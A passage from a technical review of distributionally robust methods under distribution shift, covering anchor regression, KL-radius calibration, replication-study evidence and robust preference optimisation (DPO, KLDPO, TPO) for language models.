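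Londschien replaces the average squared mean residual in the penalty with its average over the worst fraction α of the records, grouped by environment. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. For small α and γ = 1, the permitted shifts are the mixtures of the source shifts and their opposites. Differences in noise don't affect which environments count as worst, unlike in group DRO, which gives more weight to noisy sources. The guarantee therefore assumes that the target has the average noise of the sources, and the error at an unusually noisy hospital may exceed the guaranteed bound.

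### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Suppose one source hospital follows the average policy and the other is erratic, with extra days on a drip that average zero but have a variance of 2. The mean residual is then zero at both hospitals for every slope, so the penalty is also zero and anchor regression gives a slope of 1.67 for any γ.

Shen and colleagues propose DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), which compares whole risks instead of mean residuals. It minimises

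R_0(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (R_e(b) − R_0(b))

where R_0 is the risk in a reference environment, the one with the smallest risk, and the weights ω_e sum to one. With γ = 1 this is again ordinary regression on the pooled data. In the erratic-hospital example with equal weights, DRIG's slopes at γ = 1, γ = 5 and in the limit are 1.67, 1.29 and 1, the same as in the table.

The corresponding theorem covers every target whose disturbances have second moments (averages of squares and products) no larger than the reference environment's plus γ times the average amount by which the sources' second moments exceed the reference's. DRIG and anchor regression are the same when the sources differ only in their means. With two sources, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, however many variables there are, while DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the variances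 differ in every direction. The theorem assumes that the reference environment varies least in every direction, but Shen and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on the activity of ten genes in human cells, predicting one gene from the other nine. The training data were 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten smaller sets of cells, each with one of the ten genes perturbed. The targets were 50 sets with other genes perturbed. DRIG had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, which did better than group DRO. The researchers had picked the 50 sets on which ordinary regression did worst. This exaggerates the gain over ordinary regression, but it doesn't obviously favor any one of the robust methods.

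A second test was to predict heart rates in intensive care. The training data came from 784 patients in four regions of the United States, and the test data came from 67 patients at a Boston hospital. DRIG improved on pooled regression, but anchor regression did not. A single hospital with 67 patients is weak evidence for either result.

### A named mechanism with a bounded parameter

An analyst with only one source can't estimate directions of change by comparing sources, but may know which mechanism is likely to change. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, let the analyst name that mechanism and limit a parameter that alters it, while the rest of the joint distribution stays fixed.

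Their example is a model that predicts disease from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and, if so, from its result. Half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Therefore, before any results are known, 73% of tested patients and 27% of untested patients are sick. The shift adds δ to the log odds of testing for everyone. With δ = 2, doctors test 95% of the sick and 73% of the healthy, so 57% of tested and 15% of untested patients are sick. p(Y|X) changes in both groups, but δ alone determines both changes. A second parameter can let the log odds of testing change by a different amount for the sick.

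Limiting δ rules out absurd policies. Thams and colleagues compare this approach with an existing method that takes the worst 20% of cases within each group. In this example, the worst case under the existing method has doctors testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

To find the worst δ for a given model, they approximate the expected loss by a quadratic function of δ. The source data are enough to estimate its coefficients, and fast algorithms can maximise it over all δ up to a chosen length. The approximation is exact in a linear model with normal variables, like that of anchor regression, but in other models its error can grow with δ. The alternative is to reweight the source cases for each δ, but the estimates are unstable when a few weights are large.

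In the experiment, a classifier had to identify gender from artificial photographs of faces, made by a generator that took attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick as inputs. Thams and colleagues let the probability of each attribute change given the attributes that influence it. They described the change with 31 parameters and limited the length of the parameter vector to 2. On average over 100 simulations, the worst shift found by their quadratic method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, close to the method's estimate of 86.3%. Searching by reweighting found a less harmful shift, for which it estimated an accuracy of 82.1% when the actual accuracy was 88.9%. With the limit raised to 8, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

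Because the images were artificial, Thams and colleagues could generate the shifted data to check their estimates. The experiment shows that the search works when the named mechanisms are the ones that change, but not whether real photographs change in that way. The method does not cover changes in how people with given attributes look, and it evaluates an existing model rather than training a more robust one.

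### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of anchor regression in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted kidney injury within 48 hours, circulatory failure within 8 hours, and blood levels of creatinine and lactate some hours ahead. The anchor was the database each record came from.

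Londschien and colleagues used each of six core databases in turn as the target for models trained on the other five. They used three more, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, only as targets. They tried linear anchor regression and a version with boosted decision trees, but the theorem does not apply to the boosted version.

For creatinine, the penalty lowered the trees' mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. It lowered the linear version's error by 1% to 3% on three databases. To judge the size of these gains, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the target a locally trained model would need to match the penalized model. For several targets, the penalty roughly doubled that number. At the children's hospital, however, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could match even the improved model.

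These gains come from values of γ that suited each target. Cross-validation that left out one source database at a time usually chose a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three most unusual targets, so a hospital with no outcomes of its own would probably gain less. Londschien and colleagues also report that results were not positive for every task and target.

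The penalty still helped when the anchor was a set of diagnostic codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. Such codes can depend on the outcome, so they violate the model's assumptions. The result is encouraging for users, but it also suggests that the theorem does not fully explain the gains.

### Directions missing from the sources

Protecting against shifts in one direction can increase the error under shifts in another. In the example of two hospitals that differ only in prescribing, if the target hospital prescribes as they do on average but its patients are 2 units sicker, the squared error is 10.3 with ordinary regression, 15.8 with anchor regression at γ = 5, and 21 with full invariance. Anchor regression lowers the slope on days on a drip because they are an unreliable sign of severity when prescribing policies differ. At this target they are a good sign, so the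 lower slope makes too little use of them.

Nothing in the source data pointed to this problem, because severity had the same distribution at both sources. The worst case over a large enough KL ball would at least have included the change in p(Y|X). The same failure can occur when the analyst names the mechanism that may change. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the analyst leaves out a change that matters.

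*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies a milder version of the problem, in which shifts affect only the inputs but some are in directions not seen in the source data. Suppose the source hospitals differ in their use of drips but all offer the same amount of physiotherapy on average, and the target hospital offers more. Physiotherapy may be associated with longer stays because it prolongs them or because sicker patients receive it. The source data fit both explanations, which imply different errors at the target, so even unlimited source data would not determine the worst-case error.

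Kostin and colleagues therefore minimise the largest worst-case error across all explanations that fit the data. They prove that anchor regression is not optimal by this standard. On gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further behind the new method as a larger share of the test data came from unseen environments. But the new method needs an upper limit on the shift in each new direction, and the source data contain no information about its size.

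## Setting the radius and checking the assumption

The user of each robust method has to set a KL radius, a margin around the mixtures, or the factor γ in anchor regression. The user can't confirm that choice from source data when the target's outcomes are unobserved. Suppose an analyst sets a KL radius of 0.05 around B's 14%, which allows rates up to 26%. The guarantee holds if D's true rate is 20% and fails if it is 40%, but the available records have the same distribution in both cases.

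Source data can only show that a radius is too small to cover changes that have already happened. To judge whether it will cover the next change, the analyst has to assume that change will resemble earlier ones, collect some outcomes from the target, or rely on someone who knows the setting.

Formulas that derive the radius from the sample size solve a different problem. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) points out that some uncertainty sets in DRO cover only sampling noise. These sets assume no shift, and their radius shrinks as the sample grows. The radius in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also shrinks to zero, but this is justified because the method uses extra data from the target population to correct its model. A hospital that applied a sample-size formula to B's records alone would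 get a smaller radius with every new patient at B, although those patients do not make D any more similar to B.

### Comparing the sources with each other

The simplest procedure is to compute the divergence between every pair of sources and take the largest. For A, B and C this is the divergence of C from A, about 0.029. (In the other order, A from C, it is 0.025.) Whether this radius covers D depends on the centre:

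| Centre | Highest rate allowed at a radius of 0.029 | Does it include 25%? | Radius needed to include D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 18% | No | 0.092 |
| B (14%) | 23% | No | 0.042 |
| C (18%) | 28% | Yes | 0.015 |

The ball around A reaches exactly as far as C, because C determined its radius. The ball around C contains D, but only because D happens to lie on C's side of the other hospitals. If D's rate had been 5%, that ball would have missed it. Even if hospitals were random draws from one population, a new hospital would have a one in three chance of being further from A than both B and C are.

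Another procedure is to hold out each source in turn and find the radius that the remaining sources would have needed to cover it. Without C, the average of A and B is 12%, and C's divergence from it is 0.015. Without A, the average of B and C is 16%, and A's divergence from it is also 0.015. B equals the average of A and C, so the radius needed to cover it is zero. A radius of 0.015 around the average of all three extends only up to 20.4%, which is too low to include D.

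The same check works for a margin around the mixtures. A's divergence from the nearest mixture of B and C is 0.007, and C's from the nearest mixture of A and B is 0.006. A margin of 0.007 raises the highest permitted rate to 22.8%, which is closer to D's rate but still below it. With one rate per hospital, the highest and lowest rates always lie outside the mixtures of the others, so the check is informative only about how far outside they lie.

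The analyst must hold out whole environments. Randomly chosen records from all three hospitals have the same p(Y|X) as the records left for training, so testing on them can't show how p(Y|X) changes. For prediction intervals such as Ai and Ren's, the analyst checks coverage in each held-out environment. Holding out sources can still give too little protection when the target is unusual, as Londschien and colleagues concluded for three of the intensive-care databases.

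### Estimated divergences are too high in small samples

These calculations use the hospitals' true rates. With real records, chance differences between samples add to the estimated divergence. If two environments have the same distribution over k possible outcomes, and supply n and m records, the estimate averages about

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

For a yes/no outcome and 100 records from each hospital, the estimated divergence averages about 0.01 even when the true divergence is zero. With ten possible outcomes, it averages about 0.09. Taking the largest of many estimates makes the overestimate worse. If two hospitals each have 100 patients of each of fifty types, and each type has the same outcome rate at both hospitals, the largest of the fifty estimates will typically be about 0.06. A radius of 0.06 would let a rate of 10% rise to about 22%.

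The estimated divergence can also be infinite, as when the reference hospital recorded no readmissions for some type of patient and the other hospital recorded one. Adding a small count to every outcome avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the count chosen.

The analyst can measure the noise by pooling the records of two hospitals within each type of patient, reassigning them to the hospitals at random and recomputing the divergence many times. The average over these shuffles is roughly what the estimate would be if p(Y|X) had not changed. Subtracting it removes most of the bias, though a single estimate may still be far off. Grouping patients more coarsely reduces the noise, but a rise in p(Y|X) for some patients in a group can then offset a fall for others, so the radius may be too small.

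### A few outcomes from the target

Suppose D follows its first 100 patients and 25 are readmitted. A 95% confidence interval for its readmission rate runs from 17.5% to 34.3%, which corresponds to divergences from B of 0.005 to 0.13. With 1,000 patients and 250 readmissions, the divergence range narrows to 0.026 to 0.064. A cautious analyst would use the upper end as the radius.

If the 100 patients are all of one type, the radius adds nothing, because the interval already limits the readmission rate. The radius is more useful when the patients belong to many types. There are then too few patients to estimate a readmission rate for each type, but the analyst can compare the total number of readmissions with the number that the source rates predict. The gap gives a lower limit on the average divergence.

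*Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) considers a proposal of this kind for policies under covariate shift, in which target data help set the size of the uncertainty set. It calls the idea compelling but conjectures that, when the shift is large, a set big enough to yield a good policy for the target will also contain many worse distributions, making the policy too cautious. The target data would then be used only to enlarge a ball around the source, even though they could help locate the target.

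When outcomes arrive after every decision, the analyst can keep updating the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares each forecast with what happened, divides the error by its expected scale, and sets the next radius to a high quantile of such errors under similar conditions. It learns the quantile with the pinball loss. At the 95% level, this loss penalizes a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount, so the radius that minimizes it exceeds 95% of the errors. A further penalty keeps the radius from growing unnecessarily. The errors are not KL divergences, because they include the noise in single outcomes. The procedure also reacts to a new kind of change only after it has occurred.

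### Asking an expert

Few people can judge what size of KL divergence is reasonable, so it is better to ask about something familiar and compute the radius from the answer. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) starts from an expert's estimate of ρ, the probability that an input will not shift. Moving that input by one unit in one record then adds log(1/(1 − ρ)) to a total that may not exceed n log(1/λ) over n records, where the analyst chooses λ. If ρ is 90% and λ is 0.9, each move adds 2.30 and the limit averages 0.105 per record, so in the worst case the input moves by one unit in about 4.6% of records. If ρ is 60%, the share rises to 11.5%. At λ = 1 the limit is zero and nothing may shift.

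*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the method to numerical inputs and reports that performance stays strong when the stated probabilities are imprecise. Both papers limit how far the inputs move instead of a KL divergence, but a similar approach works for p(Y|X). If a clinician says that B's 14% would not exceed 30% at any comparable hospital, the radius around B is 0.085. The analyst should then work out what the same radius allows for other types of patient. A rate of 50% could rise to 70%, and a rate of 1% could rise to 7%. If the clinician finds either figure absurd, a single radius does not suit all types.

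### The smallest change that overturns a conclusion

An analyst can compute the smallest δ at which a conclusion fails, instead of choosing a radius first, and let readers judge whether a change of that size is likely. *The s-value* (2021) does this for the sign of a parameter, such as a treatment effect. If δ* is the smallest KL divergence from the source at which the parameter reaches zero, the s-value is e^{−δ*}. A value near 1 means a very small change could reverse the finding.

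Suppose D has enough beds as long as its readmission rate stays below 20%. Based on B's records, the conclusion that D has enough beds fails at a divergence of 0.013, less than half the largest divergence between sources, so it is fragile. Based on A's records, it fails only at 0.044, about one and a half times that largest divergence. An analyst who had only A's records might call the plan safe, but it would still fail at D. *The s-value* recommends that the threshold for calling a result stable depend on the shift expected between settings, so someone still has to judge how large a change is plausible.

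*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) limits the calculation to changes in p(X) and finds the smallest one at which an average treatment effect stops being positive. Suppose a training programme raises employment by 10 percentage points among people without children and lowers it by 5 points among people with children. The average effect is zero when two-thirds of participants have children. If 30% of participants in the source data have children, the required divergence is 0.285. Robustness to changes in p(X) gives no protection against a change in p(Y|X), which could reverse the average effect even if the mix of participants stayed the same.

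The paper also mentions that an advantage of KL divergence is its link to the sample size needed to detect a shift, which helps with interpreting a radius. Each new patient adds, on average, the KL divergence to the log of the likelihood ratio between the new rate and the old one, so the likelihood ratio reaches about 20 after roughly 3/δ patients. That is about 70 patients for D's divergence from B, but about 220 for the smaller change that would leave D short of beds. A hospital that monitors its outcomes would need that many before it had good evidence of the problem.

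A budget can also determine the radius. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* compares the loss in guaranteed value to an insurance premium and suggests the largest δ whose premium the decision-maker can afford. If the environment doesn't change, the actual loss is smaller than the premium, because the robust policy does better in the old environment than in its worst case. But the δ that fits the budget may be too small to cover the target. For example, starting from B's 14%, keeping six extra beds per 100 patients covers a rate of 20%, but D needs eleven.

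### What 680 replication studies found

All these procedures would be easier if something observable at the target indicated how much p(Y|X) had changed. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) looked for such a sign in *Beyond reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. Together the projects supplied 680 studies from 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. The Pipeline project covered 29 populations, and its leader invited laboratories whose participants seemed suitable for replicating findings about moral judgement. The laboratories at the 36 Many Labs 1 sites volunteered.

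For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every ordered pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. They used all the source data but only the target's covariates, which included age, gender, education, income and political ideology, to compute a 95% prediction interval for the effect that the target site would report. The interval allows for sampling error at both sites, so they could check it by seeing whether it contained the target's actual estimate.

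Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target's estimate less than 95% of the time. Jin and colleagues then adjusted for covariates with a doubly robust estimator and with entropy balancing, which reweights source participants until their covariate averages match the target's. Both methods still had coverage below 95%, sometimes lower than with no adjustment, because they underestimated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were also not consistently closer to the target's estimate than the unadjusted ones. This agrees with the welfare-to-work trials, where covariates explained a small share of the differences between sites.

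The next step was to compare the sizes of the two shifts. Let φ be a quantity whose average is the effect of interest. For a mean outcome φ is Y, and for a treatment effect it is Y divided by the probability of treatment for treated people, and minus Y divided by the probability of no treatment for the others. Let φ_S(x) be its source average for people with covariates x. The two measures are

conditional shift = E_T[φ − φ_S(X)] / sd_S(φ − φ_S(X))

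covariate shift = √( (1/L) Σ_l (E_T[X_l] − E_S[X_l])² / Var_S(X_l) )

where the sum runs over L uncorrelated covariates. Suppose that the target's participants are 4 years older on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that 60% are women instead of 50%. The standardised differences are 0.4 and 0.2, so the covariate shift is about 0.32.

In most pairs, the covariate shift was at least as large as the conditional shift. Pairs of one American and one foreign site tended to have larger shifts of both kinds than pairs within the United States. Standardisation was essential, because with other measures the pattern either disappeared or led to much wider intervals.

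The finding yields a new prediction interval that requires no outcomes from the target. The analyst adjusts the source estimate for covariates, then adds and subtracts the covariate shift times the remaining standard deviation, sd_S(φ − φ_S(X)). If reweighting the source to the target's patients gives a predicted readmission rate of 16%, the remaining standard deviation is 0.36 and the covariate shift is 0.32, the interval runs from about 5% to 27%.

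These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses in both projects. Jin and colleagues compared them with worst-case intervals based on a KL limit between the target and the reweighted source, which also reached 95% coverage but were much wider. The intervals improved further when −1 and 1 were replaced with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratio between conditional and covariate shift in data from the same sites on other hypotheses. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were far narrower than the worst-case ones and nearly as narrow as intervals calibrated on the true ratios.

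The evidence is broad, but there is less of it than the number of comparisons suggests, because many pairs share a site. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites form up to 1,260 ordered pairs per hypothesis, and one unusual site affects 70 of them. The comparison also puts the worst-case method at a disadvantage, since its wide intervals are partly due to how the radius was set. The radius was the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences over all pairs, which requires target outcomes and is biased upward in small samples. With a yes/no outcome, 100 people per site and no shift at all, that percentile would be about 0.066.

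### Many small random changes

Jin and colleagues propose a random-shift model to explain why covariate shift might limit conditional shift. U stands for the unrecorded characteristics that affect the outcome, and the model divides the possible combinations of X and U into many small pieces with equal probability at the source. It generates the target by multiplying each piece's probability by an independent random factor and rescaling the results to sum to one. The treatment probabilities do not change because the experimenters control who receives treatment.

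No single piece matters much, and the sum of many small random changes behaves like sampling noise. If v is the strength of the perturbation, and n_S and n_T are the numbers of participants, the difference between the two sites in the average of a standardised covariate has variance

1/n_S + 1/n_T + v

For the conditional shift the variance is

1/n_S + 1/n_T + v r

where r is the share of the variance of φ − φ_S(X) that X and U account for. The remaining variance comes from random assignment to treatment, which the perturbation does not affect. Since r is at most 1, the conditional shift tends to be no larger than the covariate shift. The argument depends on the random factors treating recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, so that the visible covariates are a fair sample of everything that changed.

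The model explains the direction of the finding better than it explains the 95% coverage. With many covariates, it implies that the ratio of conditional to covariate shift is roughly normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the ratio lies between −1 and 1 in only 68% of pairs. Reaching 95% requires a standard deviation of about 0.51, so the high coverage is an empirical result about these studies. To set a limit for a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest multiplying the normal quantile by a number such as 0.75. At 95%, this limits the conditional shift to 1.47 times the covariate shift, which is more cautious than limiting it to the covariate shift itself.

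They restrict the interpretation to settings like these projects, where people try to keep everything the same and many small accidents intervene. They warn against relying on the model in several other cases:

- Researchers deliberately recruit different people, such as students at one site and middle-aged adults at another.
- Researchers make the covariates identical at every site. The covariate shift is then zero whatever has happened to U, and a worst-case analysis may be necessary.
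- Researchers change the materials, the procedure or the way they assign treatment, so the sites no longer measure the same effect.

Jin and colleagues examined the first case with data on four hypotheses from 13 panels that other researchers had chosen for their diversity. Covariate shift still exceeded conditional shift for most pairs, by a wider margin than before. They suggest that researchers who seek diversity choose sites that differ mainly in observable characteristics. The intervals covered the target estimates but were much wider than necessary. Calibrating on some of the panels gave much narrower intervals for the others.

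Hospital D falls under the second case. All its patients in the example are of one type, so the covariate shift is zero and the method would predict no conditional shift, although D's rate is 11 points above B's. Comparing whole hospitals would give a nonzero covariate shift, but the random-shift model would still not describe a new discharge policy, which is one large change in a definite direction.

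### From a standardised difference to a KL radius

Jin and colleagues' measure is a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, so it can't be used directly as the radius δ. If the outcome is normal and only its mean changes, a standardised difference of t corresponds to a KL divergence of t²/2. A covariate shift of 0.32 would then suggest a radius of about 0.05. For a yes/no outcome, the conversion is approximate. For example, D's rate is 0.317 standard deviations above B's, which converts to a divergence of 0.050, but the true divergence is 0.042.

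Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, a difference in means gives only a lower limit on the divergence. A lemma in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) shows that the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a rise of 0.11 requires a divergence of at least 0.024. The divergence can be infinite even when the means are equal. For example, the mean length of stay could remain at 6 days while the target gained an outcome that never occurred at the source. The difference in means also averages over X, so opposite changes at different values of X can cancel.

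This matters little for predicting a mean. Limiting the KL divergence, averaged over X, to δ lets the mean move by about √(2δ) standard deviations. Setting δ to half the squared covariate shift therefore gives nearly the same interval as Jin and colleagues' method, so the KL ball is no more cautious. Its radius then differs between targets instead of being a single high percentile for all pairs. For other purposes, such as limiting the divergence at each x or guarding against rare severe outcomes, the conversion does not justify the radius.

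### Signs of a radius that is too small or too large

Several observations suggest that a radius is too small:

- It excludes one of the sources.
- The loss in held-out environments exceeds the computed worst case more often than the analyst intended.
- The first outcomes from the target are hard to reconcile with it. If the radius allows at most 20% and 35 of the first 100 patients return, chance is a poor explanation.
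- It shrank when the sources supplied more records, although the differences between them stayed the same.

Others suggest that it is too large:

- The worst case equals the largest possible loss. For a source rate of 10%, this happens once the radius reaches log 10, or about 2.3.
- The robust predictor gives nearly the same answer for every patient, whatever their inputs.
- Ordinary training does better in every held-out environment, including the most unusual one.
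- Shuffling records between hospitals produces divergences of the same size, so the radius mostly reflects noise.
- It permits rates that people who know the setting consider impossible.

With three hospitals, the checks on held-out environments are weak evidence either way. A radius can also be too small for one type of patient and too large for another, as in the earlier comparison of B and D. A separate radius for each type would fit better, but each would be estimated from fewer records.

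## Applying the assumptions to human preference data for language models

To adjust a language model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Here X is the prompt with its two answers, and Y is the choice. p(Y|X) differs between groups of people and changes over time, so a model trained on one group's choices may suit other users badly. Developers often have many of the new users' prompts but few of their choices, much like hospital D.

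### From choices to a trained model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a reward r and assumes that people choose the first answer with probability

e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂})

The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the first response's reward minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The same reward function applies to everyone, so when two groups disagree, it can only represent a compromise between their preferences.

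Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the rewards from people's choices, then trains the model π to maximise the average reward minus β D(π||π_ref), where π_ref is the model before this training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward estimate. The best π multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^{r/β} and rescales, so a difference in rewards equals the margin

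m = β [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]

If people chose y₁, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^{−m}). This is ordinary log loss for a classifier that predicts y₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^{−m}), so the earlier worst-case results apply. With β = 0.1, training must multiply the odds of writing y₁ instead of y₂ by about 59,000 for the classifier to predict y₁ with 75% probability. Such factors are less extreme than they sound, because an answer's probability is the product of hundreds of word probabilities.

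### A KL ball around the preference records

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which minimises the worst-case DPO loss over all distributions within a KL radius of the source. The method is meant to protect against changes in preferences, but its KL bound applies to the joint distribution of prompts, answers and choices. Suppose that one type of comparison makes up a tenth of the data, and that 70% of annotators prefer the longer answer in it but only 40% of the new users do. The divergence of p(Y|X) for this type is 0.19, so the joint divergence is 0.019. A joint radius of 0.019 covers this change, but it also covers a rise in the type's share from 10% to 16% with no change in preferences.

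The difference matters more with real records, where most pairs of answers appear once, with one recorded choice. The recorded p(Y|X) is 0 or 1 for each of these pairs, so a KL ball around the records can only change how often they occur. This reweighting can imitate a change in preferences only through similar pairs, for example by giving more weight to comparisons in which someone preferred the shorter answer.

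KLDPO approximates the worst case by exponential tilting within each training batch. A comparison with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to e^{ℓ/τ}, where the temperature τ is 1/t in the earlier notation. The user sets τ instead of the radius, so the radius changes during training. If the losses in a batch are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.005, τ = 0.01 corresponds to a radius of about 0.125, and doubling the standard deviation raises the radius to 0.5.

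### The KL bound and the KL penalty

KLDPO involves two KL divergences. The penalty β D(π||π_ref) limits how far training can move the model's answers from the starting model's. The bound D(Q||P) ≤ δ limits how far the target preference data may differ from the source data. A large penalty does not guarantee that the model will suit users with other preferences, since the starting model may suit them no better.

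The two can still have the same effect. Suppose that 80% of people choose y₁ in some comparison. Plain DPO has its lowest loss at m = log 4. The loss for choosing y₂ is higher than the loss for choosing y₁ by exactly m, so KLDPO multiplies the weight of the minority's choices by e^{m/τ}. The best margin then satisfies e^m = 4e^{−m/τ}, which gives

m = log 4 / (1 + 1/τ)

This is the same model that plain DPO would produce with β multiplied by 1 + 1/τ. The equivalence holds for all comparisons at once if the network can set every margin freely. It is only approximate in practice, because real networks can't do this and training usually stops early. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.01 in all their Llama runs and τ between 0.005 and 0.1, so the equivalent β lies between 0.11 and 2.01. Without a comparison to plain DPO at a larger β, we can't tell from the experiments how much of any gain comes from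 staying closer to the starting model.

### What the guarantee and the experiments support

The guarantee concerns sampling error. Xu and colleagues assume that the log probability of an answer is linear in known features, and that the differences between paired answers cover every direction of feature space under every distribution in the ball. The estimated parameters then approach the robust optimum at the rate n^{−1/4}, slower than the n^{−1/2} rate for plain DPO.

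The constant is also very large. The number of comparisons needed grows with e^{L/λ}, where L is the highest possible loss and λ the lowest permitted temperature. L is at least log 2, the loss before training, so at λ = 0.01 the factor exceeds 10³⁰.

The first experiment changed p(Y|X) directly. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on artificial preferences that weighted fear at 90% and anger at 10%, then evaluated it with the weights moved towards anger. Plain DPO did best near the training weights and got worse as the weights changed, while KLDPO and WDPO, a version based on transport distance, stayed stable. In a second experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both robust methods beat DPO on five scores from a reward model, three of which were not used in training.

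The largest gains were on a public set of benchmarks, but they depend on a weak baseline. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with plain DPO in a different set-up, but used the same reward model to generate preferences.

| Benchmark | Plain DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | Plain DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 75% | 75.4% |
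| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 3% | 22% | 19.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 44% | 36% | 38.0% |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 50% | 51% | 51.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29% | 31% | 30.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33% | 37% | 36.8% |

Jian and Yang's plain DPO model scored within 3 points of KLDPO on every row. Xu and colleagues' plain DPO model scored 3% in mathematics, below the 8% of their 1-billion-parameter model, and its instruction-following score fell from 62% after two passes over the data to 53% after four. This suggests that DPO training damaged the model and that KLDPO limited the damage. The benchmarks also mostly measure correctness, so they are weak evidence about users with different preferences.

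### Mixtures of known groups

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) made the mixture assumption instead. Their method applies group DRO to the DPO loss and treats known groups of people as the sources.

They also add the group's name to the prompt. Suppose that 80% of one group and 30% of another prefer y₁. A model given the group's name can learn both rates, so p(Y|X) no longer changes and only the mix of groups is uncertain. This is the same remedy as recording which patients live alone. Without the name, the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss is 50%. The margin is then zero, and the model keeps its initial preference between the two answers.

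Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on survey responses from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They used a squared loss with a finite target margin because DPO can push margins up without limit when every pair has a single label. The robust version improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-off group and narrowed the gap between groups. All five countries supplied training data, so the test does not show how the model would perform on a country absent from training.

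Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and that their method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. Unlike KLDPO, the method also needs group labels.

### Limiting changes in the choices alone

Later methods separate changes in prompts from changes in preferences. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to guard against new prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead keeps the distribution of prompts and answers fixed and lets only the choice probabilities change. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts but not the disagreement and noise in human preferences. Any change in prompts could also be detected from the new users' unlabelled prompts.

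Limiting p(Y|X) with KL divergence requires a choice probability strictly between 0 and 1 for each pair, for example from several annotators. Jian and Yang avoid this requirement by using transport distance, which lets up to a share ρ of the choices flip for every pair. Because a flip raises the loss by m, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^{−m}) + ρ max(m, 0)

For positive margins, this is the average loss when a share ρ of the labels has been reversed. Minimizing it is a standard technique called label smoothing. For any ρ below 1/2, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ). At ρ = 0.05 that margin is 2.9, so training moves the predicted probability of the recorded choice towards 95% instead of 100%.

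Jian and Yang's full method, TPO, adds separate limits for prompts and for the mix of groups. They tested it on preferences built from emotion scores, like those in Xu and colleagues' first experiment. When only the preferences changed, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average accuracy of 82.9% with plain DPO, 84.0% with WDPO and 85.4% with TPO. The limit on flipped choices, which is designed for changes in p(Y|X), gave 83.3% on its own. This was less than the 85.0% from the limit on prompts alone, which is designed for changes in p(X). With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, WDPO did worse than plain DPO, at 85.3% against 86.9%. Jian and Yang did not test KLDPO.

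*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends limits on the choices to rankings of several answers. Its robust loss splits exactly into the ordinary loss and the loss under the worst ranking. The method helped most when the training data often ranked the wrong answer first. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and chi-squared limits to short spans of text within an answer, and notes that robust methods are often more cautious or take more compute to train.

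### Mislabelled comparisons

A comparison can have a high loss because it records a minority's preference or because the annotator clicked the wrong answer. KLDPO's weight depends only on the loss, so it treats both cases alike.

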